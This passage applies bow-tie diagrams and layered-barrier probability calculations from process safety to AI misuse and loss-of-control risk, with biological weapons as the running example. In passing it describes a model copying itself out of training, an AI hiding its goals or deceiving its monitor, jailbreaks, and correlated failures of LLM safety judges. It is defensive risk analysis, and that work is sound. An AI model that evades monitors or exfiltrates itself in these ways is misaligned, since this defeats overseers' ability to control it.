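The company can close an attacker's account, but someone who steals the weights has no account to close, and the company would never see the conversation. The standard diagram does not show this difference because every threat leads to every consequence through the same top event. The most dangerous path therefore appears to have a mitigative barrier that it lacks. The analysts can fix this by adding a second bow-tie whose top event is that someone outside the company has a usable copy of the weights. One of its consequences then becomes a threat in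 the original diagram.

### Moving the top event

The analysts could also have put the loss of control at another moment. For the jailbreak path, three possible choices would sort the same safeguards as follows:

| Top event | Safeguards on the left | Safeguards on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts to write a harmful answer | Refusal training | Answer filter, account closure, police, DNA suppliers, public health |
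| The attacker receives the help | Refusal training, answer filter | Account closure, police, DNA suppliers, public health |
| The attacker has a usable weapon | Refusal training, answer filter, account closure, police, DNA suppliers | Public health |

The choice of top event affects what the company pays attention to, though it doesn't make any safeguard better or worse. With the earliest top event, the company would record every harmful answer that the filter caught, which would provide plenty of evidence about how well the refusal training works. But staff might come to regard top events as routine, since most would do no damage.

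With the latest possible top event, the developer might go for years without one occurring and learn little from its own records. The list of threats would also grow, because an attacker could get help from a textbook, a skilled friend or another company's model. The developer's safeguards would cover only a few of those paths. A health ministry planning for biological attacks might want this version, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would find most of the diagram outside its control.

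The middle choice suits the developer better because it marks the point at which dangerous help leaves the company's service. But this event is harder to recognise than a petrol spill, which a tank operator can see. The company needs an expert to judge whether an answer was hard to find elsewhere, and that judgement changes as other tools improve. If the attacker is using stolen weights, the company may never find out that the top event has happened.

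### Bow-ties for AI systems

Researchers suggested bow-tie analysis for AI before most AI companies had safety frameworks. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries for companies trying to build AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. They recommended bow-tie analysis and described two possible diagrams.

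In one of Koessler and Schuett's bow-tie diagrams, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The model might already have access to extra hardware, or might persuade someone to provide it. Disconnecting the training computers from other networks could prevent this, and so could a rule that several people must authorise access. If the model copied itself anyway, the company might not notice, or might not know whether it had found every copy. The right side of the diagram therefore includes automatic detection of copies and an incident response plan.

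The second diagram is closer to the biological example. In its top event, users get around the safeguards on a model's programming interface, such as limits on how many requests they can send. They might open several accounts or steal other users' access keys, and could then use the model's answers to train their own model. Authentication and limits on the number of devices per key would come before the top event, and alerts for unusual use, human review and account suspension would come after it. Koessler and Schuett offered these diagrams as illustrations and didn't test whether the controls would work. They advised companies to start with bow-ties, which are quick to learn, and to use STPA for more complex problems.

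For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams who built AI agents for users, and had them draw bow-ties about their own products. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, placed it in the centre of an online whiteboard, and added its causes, its consequences and the controls on each side.

Many of the controls limited the agents' autonomy. Fifteen developers restricted how an agent could adapt, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps. Seven required a person to approve or revise what the agent did, and nine controlled which data and tools it could use. Some tried to make every action reversible, although others pointed out that this isn't always possible. Fourteen added checks on the agent's work, often with a second language model as the judge.

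Seventeen developers worried that these controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on unpredictable language models. One said of such a check that "you are introducing another point of failure". Another used a disclaimer to warn users about mistakes and called it "a crappy solution". Ten said they struggled to assess agent risks, which made it hard to know which controls they needed or whether the ones they had were enough.

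This is useful evidence about what developers put on a bow-tie when asked for one. A strict reviewer would remove some of these controls or move them to side branches, because a disclaimer can't stop an agent from acting and a second language model may make the same mistake as the one it is checking. The study does not show whether drawing the diagrams made any product safer, since Lee and colleagues used them to structure the interviews and did not compare them with another method. All the developers worked for one company and already had experience addressing risks. They mostly worried about wrong answers, leaked data and damage to connected systems, whereas a team dealing with weapons misuse would face a more determined adversary.

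### A bow-tie with probabilities

A preprint posted in June 2026 quantified a much larger bow-tie. Its top event was humans losing control of an advanced AI system by 2070. Six threats could lead to that event, including an AI seeking power, an AI hiding its real goals during training, and people using AI as a weapon. Each threat had two or three preventive barriers, and each of six consequences had two or three mitigative barriers.

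To calculate the risk from one threat, the analysts multiplied the chance that it arises by the chance that each barrier fails. They put the chance of hidden goals at 20%. Training the AI to accept correction had a 60% chance of failing, monitoring 50%, and techniques for aligning more capable systems 45%. This path contributed 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7%. The analysts then added the six paths and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs. The median total was 12.8%, with 90% of the results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

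This range is far too narrow to reflect how uncertain the estimate is. The simulation varied each input independently, so high values for some inputs tended to cancel low values for others. With every input at the low end of its stated range, the same sum gives about 4%, and with every input at the high end, it gives about 30%. The errors could easily be in the same direction, because experts who are too confident about one safeguard may be too confident about the others.

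The calculation's inputs have weak support. To estimate how often a sandbox would fail, the analysts drew partly on informal games in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. They noted that they had inferred many other values from an expert's writing, without a direct quotation. The result agreed with published expert estimates, but it drew on some of them, so the agreement is not an independent check. The calculation also assumed that barriers fail independently, although an AI that could deceive its monitor might well defeat its correction training too.

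The claim that mitigation would work in most scenarios is wrong by the preprint's own formula. The analysts reported an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control were lost. But they had already multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mainly because loss of control is unlikely in the model. Without that factor, the same inputs total about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds six consequences that could each score up to 10.

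The result also depends on how the analysts drew the diagram. They listed a disabled off switch as a threat, but it is a failed safeguard and doesn't cause an AI to do anything. Under the CCPS and Energy Institute approach, it would more naturally be a degradation factor on other paths. Removing it as a separate threat would lower the result by about two percentage points, even with no new evidence about AI.

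The exercise can still show which guesses matter most. When the analysts moved all six threat probabilities from low to high, the result rose from about 8% to about 18%. When they changed the alignment barriers, it varied only between about 11.5% and 14%. This comparison needs care because the first test changed every threat, while the second changed only three of the 17 preventive barriers. A developer should not use the 12.8% figure to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because its inputs are expert guesses and the calculation does not make them more reliable.

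### Benefits and weaknesses

Drawing a bow-tie is useful mainly because it forces people to connect each safeguard to a cause. In the biological example, a manager can see at once that the company's filters, however good, do nothing about stolen weights. An auditor can point to a line with a single barrier and ask what happens if that barrier fails. Neither needs special training to read the diagram.

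A good bow-tie diagram is harder to draw than to read. *Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies* (2018) warns that people who find the diagrams easy to read may assume they are also easy to make. The biological example needed two rows for trusted access and a separate diagram for theft, and a team in a hurry could have missed both.

Koessler and Schuett mainly object that bow-ties represent harm as a simple chain of events and leave out interactions. If managers rushed every check to match a rival's launch, the bow-tie would show unrelated weaknesses on separate paths, even though one decision had caused them all. Some practitioners reply that a bow-tie needn't explain how accidents happen and can simply summarise the controls an organisation relies on. This defence is reasonable as long as nobody treats the number of barriers on the diagram as a measure of safety.

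Bow-ties may also be better at recording what people already know than at revealing anything new. A team can't add a barrier against a jailbreak that nobody has thought of. This is a reason to be careful with Koessler and Schuett's advice to start with the simpler method. A first bow-tie quickly shows which safeguards a company has, but the team should add to it as STPA, testing and real incidents reveal new threats. Some of the diagrams will need tight security, because an attacker could use them to find weak defences.

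Johnson and colleagues suggest that a company new to the method start by piloting two or three diagrams, and they estimate that a major refinery or chemical plant probably needs 20 to 30. They have seen experts spend so long perfecting their bow-ties that nobody uses them. To avoid this, they propose regular meetings at which operators, maintenance staff and engineers ask what has changed, which barriers are working, and whether it is safe to carry on. If the answer filter in the biological example stopped working properly, the people at such a meeting would have to decide whether to suspend the service, add temporary checks, or keep the service running while engineers repaired the filter.

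## Which safeguards count as barriers, and how much they reduce risk

Process safety engineers test each safeguard shown on a bow-tie diagram before they call it a barrier. They can then estimate how often each barrier fails and calculate how often harm would occur despite all of them.

### The barrier test

According to training slides by the risk management company DNV GL and the bow-tie software maker CGE, a preventive barrier is effective if it can by itself keep a threat from becoming the top event. It is independent if it shares no failure modes with the other barriers, and auditable if someone can check that it works when needed. Engineers also want a barrier to be independent of the threat itself. For example, an alarm that warns of power cuts shouldn't rely on mains power.

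A passive barrier works simply by being there. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, gives the example of a dike. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a test computer with no network connection. Most other AI safeguards are active, which means they have to detect a problem, decide what to do and act, and they can fail at any of these steps.

Training, supervision and written procedures do not count as barriers because they only help a barrier work. Energy Safety Canada's *A Barrier Focused Approach* (2020), a guide for oil and gas companies, makes the same distinction.

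The table applies the test to five common AI safeguards. The threat, taken from the biological-misuse diagram, is someone with an ordinary account trying to jailbreak the model.

| Safeguard | Can it detect, decide and act? | Can it stop the threat alone? | Is it independent? | Can someone audit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, all inside the model | Yes, if the model recognises the request | Partly, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool a filter | Yes, by attacking it | A barrier, but a fragile one |
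| Output classifier | Only if software withholds the answers it flags | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, with tests and logs | A barrier once it can block answers |
| Account ban | Only with a detector to trigger it | Only if it comes before the harmful answer | Not if the output classifier triggers it | Yes, from account records | A separate barrier only if it has its own detector |
| Usage policy | No | No | Doesn't apply | Only that it exists and users accepted it | Supports account bans |
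| Staff training | No | No | Doesn't apply | Yes, but only as training | Supports human reviewers |

Account bans are easy to miscount as separate barriers. If a company closes an account after the output classifier has flagged three requests, a harmful answer that the classifier misses reaches the user and doesn't count towards a ban. Listing the classifier and the ban as two barriers would therefore count the same detector twice. The ban is still useful because it limits how often someone can try.

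Refusal training passes the test, but some engineers would be uneasy about relying on it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare fixing a model's safety problems by adjusting the model to a fox guarding the henhouse. They work on critical systems such as aircraft controls, where designers often add a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks the main one. Because the guard is simple, engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than the system it checks. An output classifier is separate from the model, but it is usually a trained model too, so it provides only part of the benefit of a simple guard.

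A barrier can pass the test and still be unreliable. The Chemical Engineer's *Using Bow Ties to Classify Barriers* treats a barrier's importance in preventing a major accident separately from how reliably it works when needed. A company could depend heavily on a filter that often fails, so it would need to estimate the filter's failure rate.

### Multiplying the failure probabilities

Layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, multiplies probabilities much as the loss-of-control bow-tie did, but starts with how often a threat occurs. Each *p* is a barrier's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed:

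frequency of harm = frequency of threat × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 100 serious attempts a year to get weapons help from a model, and that each of three barriers lets through 10% of the attempts that reach it. Ten attempts get past the first barrier, one gets past the second, and on average 0.1 gets past the third. The company should expect about one success every ten years. "Harm" here means that the attacker gets the help. To estimate how often an attack follows, analysts would also multiply this rate by the chance that the attacker can use the help and that barriers outside the company fail.

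The calculation is right only if the barriers fail independently. The second barrier receives only the requests that get past the first, and these may well be harder to recognise than the average request. The formula should therefore use the second barrier's failure rate on those requests, which could be 50% even if its overall rate is 10%.

With many barriers, the estimated risk depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 10%. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, the same as with a single technique.

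### Common-cause failure

Real barriers fall somewhere between these extremes. A shared cause of failure might be a faulty software update that switches off both a filter and the alerts for human reviewers, or a managerial decision like the rushed launch in the last section.

Engineers often describe the overlap with a beta factor, the fraction of a barrier's failures that come from a cause affecting all the barriers. Suppose the fraction is 20% in the invented example. Each barrier fails 10% of the time, so a shared cause defeats all three in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of attempts. The other 80% of each barrier's failures are independent, and the chance that three of those coincide is (0.8 × 0.1)³, or about 0.05%. Together:

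0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.0205

With 100 attempts a year, that is about two successes a year instead of one every ten years. The table shows how the total changes with the number of barriers.

| Barriers, each failing 10% of the time | Successes a year if failures are independent | Successes a year if 20% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
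| 4 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

A fourth barrier of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause defeats it too. However many such barriers the company adds, the total can't fall below two a year. A fourth barrier that doesn't share the cause and also fails 10% of the time would cut the total to about 0.2. Even one that failed half the time would cut it to about one, which is much better than adding another barrier of the same kind. So a developer choosing its next safeguard should look for one that works differently from those it has, even if it is less reliable on its own.

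A lasting common cause of failure also concentrates harm in time. If an update disables the filter and the alerts for a week, several attackers may succeed in that week and none for months before or after. A company could overestimate how well its barriers work after a long quiet period.

### Repeated attempts

The filter in the first section missed only 1% of requests, but 100 independent attempts gave an attacker a 63% chance of getting through. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

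The same formula works for several barriers together. Suppose one attacker makes all 100 attempts in the invented example. If the barriers fail independently, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If 20% of failures are shared, each attempt has a 2.05% chance, and the attacker's overall chance rises to about 87%.

If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker facing the 1% filter has about a 3% chance of success per account. With 30 accounts, the attacker gets 90 attempts and about a 60% chance. How much the ban reduces risk therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

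The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of real attackers. Some succeed less often than it predicts because they keep sending nearly the same request and the filter keeps blocking it. Skilled attackers succeed more often because they look for requests that defeat every barrier at once, so an average failure rate is a poor guide. Collman, Rogero and Brewer warn in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that covering 99% of the ways in can mean defending successfully only 1% of the time against a system optimised to find gaps.

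Attackers also share what works. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, hundreds of people can use it, and the next attempt's chance of success may jump from 1% to nearly 100% until the company fixes the flaw. The frequency of attempts can also change, for example if strong filters lead attackers to switch to a weaker service or to stealing the weights. Engineers at a chemical plant, by contrast, can treat a pump's failure rate as fairly stable because a pump doesn't choose when to fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the related point that layered defences help but are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents.

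### Evidence that AI safeguards fail together

The best recent measurement is of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them. The five safeguards were a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of the action, and four language models acting as judges.

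Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. Fitting the beta-factor formula to this result gives a shared fraction of about 46%, more than twice the invented 20%. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and the rules combined with one of the judges missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

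Yang also converted these results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two independent layers.

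A safeguard's individual score was a poor guide to how much it would add to other safeguards. When Yang extended the rules, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no additional actions that any group of three judges had missed. Combining judges from different companies didn't clearly help either, because they still tended to miss the same actions.

Adding fixed rules is not enough. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they had not been written for, involving cloud services and software supply chains. If two safeguards fail independently and one misses half of the dangerous actions, it will also miss half of those the other misses.

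The miss rate for one of the judges in Yang's study depends on the "act" part of the barrier test, because the judge often sent doubtful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The study had no human reviewers, so which figure is right for a real company depends on whether someone reads the referrals and stops the action in time.

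The study did not test the safeguards against anyone trying to get past them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Yang found no statistical link between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but did not establish that the two were independent. The judges' failures may overlap partly because some actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Yang estimated that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured. If difficulty is the main cause, a different judge reading the same text may not help much. A safeguard that uses other information, such as whether the agent has permission to access a file, might do better.

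*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards against misuse and found that they did not fail independently. Much of the overlap in their failures was related to how hard a request was to block. Estimates based on the safeguards' individual results understated how much got through all seven.

In a 1986 software experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs that different people had written to the same specification would fail independently, and found that they often failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and these programs also had substantial failures in common. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as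 a judge favours models similar to itself. If that pattern holds, a company that uses its newest model to check that same model may get less protection with each generation.

Dung and Mai analyzed seven techniques for training or designing safe models and tentatively concluded, on theoretical grounds, that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, safety measures often make a product slower, costlier or less capable, and a company unwilling to accept that may weaken several of them at once.

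### Are the numbers worth having?

People with experience of older industries often say these calculations are worth doing for frontier AI, even with so many doubtful assumptions. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that risk assessors usually round probabilities to the nearest power of ten. They mainly want to know whether something is likely to happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand. In a well-run refinery, the highest yearly risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission.

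The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. The engineer also concedes that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people, so the essay's case for applying them is stronger for a misuse filter than for safeguards against loss of control.

Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess. They argue that publishing the number is useful largely because critics who think it is wrong then have something to correct. A company that gives no number still has to decide whether to release its model, and that decision implies some view of the risk.

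SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to produce such estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides a cyberattack into up to 14 stages, estimates how much a model would help with each, and calculates a range for the expected yearly damage. But human experts estimated the model's effect for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. Language models simulated experts for the rest. The method also leaves out alternative routes an attacker might take, and it doesn't give the chance that damage exceeds a particular amount. A regulator might care more about that chance than about the average.

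*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes the fullest case for not yet relying on such numbers. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption the report calls "rarely justified". Accounting for dependencies quickly becomes difficult, since five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. Nobody can check the results against experience either, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened. A more detailed model may therefore only look more accurate. Most models also cover just a few scenarios, so their estimates of total risk may be too low.

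Supporters answer that other industries estimate risks despite a lack of data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a long accident record first, but a less convincing defence of particular estimates for AI, because nuclear engineers can specify how their equipment fails much better than AI developers can specify how their systems fail. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on, and that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is somewhat circular.

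A more modest defence of rough numbers is that they can rank safeguards even when the total is unreliable. Some workshop participants favoured building several models with different assumptions and checking whether the same measure came out as most helpful in each. In the invented example, if the shared fraction of failures is anywhere from 5% to 50%, the three barriers let through between about 0.6 and 5 attacks a year, too wide a range to settle whether the service is safe enough. But across that range, a fourth barrier of the same kind reduces the total by at most 13%, while an equally reliable one without the shared cause reduces it by 90%, so the company can choose between them without knowing the exact fraction.

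Numbers are much less useful for showing that a risk is acceptable, because that requires a credible upper limit on the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers of critical systems have to state both how safe a system is and how confident they are in that judgement. They think that attacking a model to see whether it fails gives very low confidence. They also think that different safeguards together are more reliable than one, but that it is very hard to say by how much.

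Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. Civil aviation rules, for example, require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. An AI developer could similarly require, for its most dangerous tasks, that no single jailbreak, software update or employee can defeat every barrier on a path. Engineers would still have to look hard for shared causes of failure, but they wouldn't need to know how many attacks to expect in a year.

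## How information hazards differ from physical hazards

Engineers developed bow-tie diagrams and barrier calculations for physical hazards such as gas, petrol and heavy machinery, but the main hazard of a public AI model is what people can learn from it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards but does not assess how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of sharing knowledge.

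Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to a model that can explain how to make a weapon. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. Even proof that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, can encourage others to try. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an effective method of attack, even one that is already public, because this helps an attacker who would otherwise have to search through countless options for one that works.

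A model can create information hazards by supplying details, suggesting an idea, or picking out the most promising method from thousands of published papers. Even if the information is already on the internet, a harmful answer can help an attacker who didn't know which page to read. The model can also answer follow-up questions, which a published paper can't.

### A gas tank and a model

The table compares a tank of chlorine with a model that can explain how to make a weapon.

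| Property | Tank of chlorine | Model that can explain a weapon | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A leak leaves less gas in the tank | The model loses nothing by answering, and anyone can copy the answer perfectly | The developer can't limit a release by keeping a smaller stock |
| Distance | The gas thins out as it spreads | The thousandth copy is as complete as the first | Distance protects nobody |
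| Recall | Operators can shut a valve, and the escaped gas disperses | Nobody can find and delete every copy | Barriers after the release are weak |
| Recipient | The gas harms anyone who breathes enough of it | The answer is useful only to someone with the right skills and materials, and dangerous mainly if they intend harm | The danger depends on who receives the answer |
| Adaptation | The gas doesn't look for gaps | Users look for gaps and share the ones they find | One bypass can defeat a barrier for everyone |

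If a fixed amount of gas spreads over the ground as a half-sphere, doubling the radius cuts the average concentration to an eighth. Emergency planners can therefore estimate how far away people need to be. The danger from information depends instead on how many people receive it. Suppose one person in a million has the skill, materials and intent to use a set of instructions. The expected number of capable attackers would be 0.001 if a thousand randomly chosen people received them, and ten if ten million did.

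Most harmful answers will never hurt anyone, because the recipient must be able to act on them. This helps the developer but also makes the risk harder to estimate. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect a lone attacker to gain information and help with troubleshooting but still to struggle in the laboratory. An organised group can pool its skills, and an insider can get around checks that would stop a stranger. A state may gain little relative to what it can already do, but its specialists could do more with a small improvement. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its users, separately for each type of attacker. On the biological bow-tie, a genuine researcher who misuses trusted access could do far more with the same answer than a novice with a jailbreak, so the two paths need different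 estimates of what happens after the model answers.

Some physical hazards share features with information hazards. A pathogen makes copies of itself, and nobody can recall it once it's released. Chemical plants also have to guard against saboteurs, who adapt as jailbreakers do.

### Noticing a release and responding to it

A harmful answer is harder to recognise than a petrol spill, so a clean incident record may mean only that nobody spotted the failures. Publishing a model's weights makes failures even harder to spot. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. The framework describes open release as irreversible, whereas a company can still publish a closed model's weights later. That description is notable because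 Z.AI, which produced the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, is a Chinese company that releases open models.

Users can also weaken safeguards built into the weights. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Another technique, weight locking, makes such retraining less effective, but informed attackers have partly overcome it.

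Copying also multiplies the effect of a single bypass. Once someone has stripped the safeguards from an open model and posted the result, others can download it without repeating the work. Copying helps defenders too when the model runs on a hosted service, where one repair protects every user at once. With open weights, a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it, and attackers will keep using the unrepaired version.

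For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to act on lower levels of dangerous capability than a hosted service would need to. This seems right, since waiting too long is a less serious mistake than releasing too early. Waiting delays the real benefits of open release, such as independent research and the ability to run a model on private data without sending the data to a company, but a developer can't undo the harm from an early release.

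Barriers that act after information has been released are weak but still worth having. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that company policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. A developer that discovers a leak of weapons instructions can't retrieve them, but it can warn DNA suppliers and health authorities. It will do so faster if it already knows whom to call and what to tell them.

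### Marginal risk

The harm from releasing information also depends on what people could already do. Marginal risk is the increase over that baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the baseline risk from historical rates and case studies that don't involve language models, then estimating how much the models add. The second estimate depends on what a model is compared with. If novices have a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet alone, 3% with the best existing open model, and 3.2% with a new model, the new model adds 2.2 percentage points compared with the internet alone but only 0.2 compared with the existing model.

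Researchers have used both internet access and existing models as baselines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release model with internet access, using 527 usable teams of non-specialists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with other open models. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models and well above the 31% reference score for human experts. But four other models scored 60% or more, and Reflection AI concluded that Beam's biological capabilities were within the existing range. It rated the risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam did not materially add to the threat from comparable open models.

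This argument is reasonable if an attacker could use one of the rival models instead and nobody can withdraw those rivals. But it doesn't address whether the existing level of risk is acceptable. Its baseline also moves, and it won't come back down because open releases are irreversible. Test scores may also miss other changes. Reflection AI says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class, so a model with no new knowledge could still make existing knowledge accessible to more people.

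Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial is weak support for that conclusion because, without a group limited to the internet, it couldn't measure how much either model helped. The zeros do suggest that the task was hard for novices with either model.

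### Materials and DNA screening

Turning instructions into a weapon requires physical materials, which are finite and which people can refuse to supply. The Frontier Model Forum lists several barriers at this stage that AI developers don't control. DNA suppliers can screen orders and check their customers, laboratories can vet staff, and governments can restrict exports of dangerous materials and equipment. Regulators could also license cloud labs, which are automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

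DNA synthesis is especially important because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. Suppliers compare orders with databases of known dangerous sequences, which works less well when a harmful sequence doesn't resemble anything in the database. Chan and colleagues describe research in which AI protein-design tools produced variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening did not reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the flaw responsibly, and revised screening methods caught substantially more. Suppliers also can't see everything a customer buys elsewhere. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, could let users avoid screening unless manufacturers build tamper-resistant checks into them.

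A developer therefore needs evidence of how well DNA suppliers' screening works before relying on it in its own risk estimate. If the suppliers in turn expect AI companies to catch dangerous users, each may be relying on a barrier that the other has neglected.

Materials also matter because people without harmful intent can have accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring more hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories into advanced biology. It proposes requiring users to show evidence of good biosafety practice before they get managed access to the most capable models. An AI company could then refuse access to a well-meaning laboratory that passes identity checks but has poor physical containment.

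### A laboratory test of the skill barrier

Much of the skill a biologist needs is tacit knowledge learned by doing, such as how to tell whether cells look healthy. The best evidence on whether language models help novices with it comes from the randomised trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and worked on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus carrying a gene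 for a green fluorescent protein. Staff gave them objectives and safety training but no protocols.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

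So few people finished that the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results for partial progress were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

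In the transcripts, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Novices may not have known enough to notice these errors, which may explain why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

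More than nine in ten participants in the trial failed to complete the core tasks even in an equipped laboratory, which is good evidence that laboratory skill was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025. But the trial is poor evidence of how much a model could help an attacker at most. A real attempt would be harder in that the attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, but the attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a newer model.

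Researchers disagree about how long tacit knowledge will remain an obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that the barrier is overstated and that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus. They also cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as novices with only the internet. These findings can be consistent with the wet-lab trial, because a person can know the right step and still carry it out badly. A developer is better off treating the need for hands-on skill as an assumption than as a safeguard, because nobody maintains it and a better model or a clearer video could reduce it without anyone noticing.

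### What to publish about safeguards

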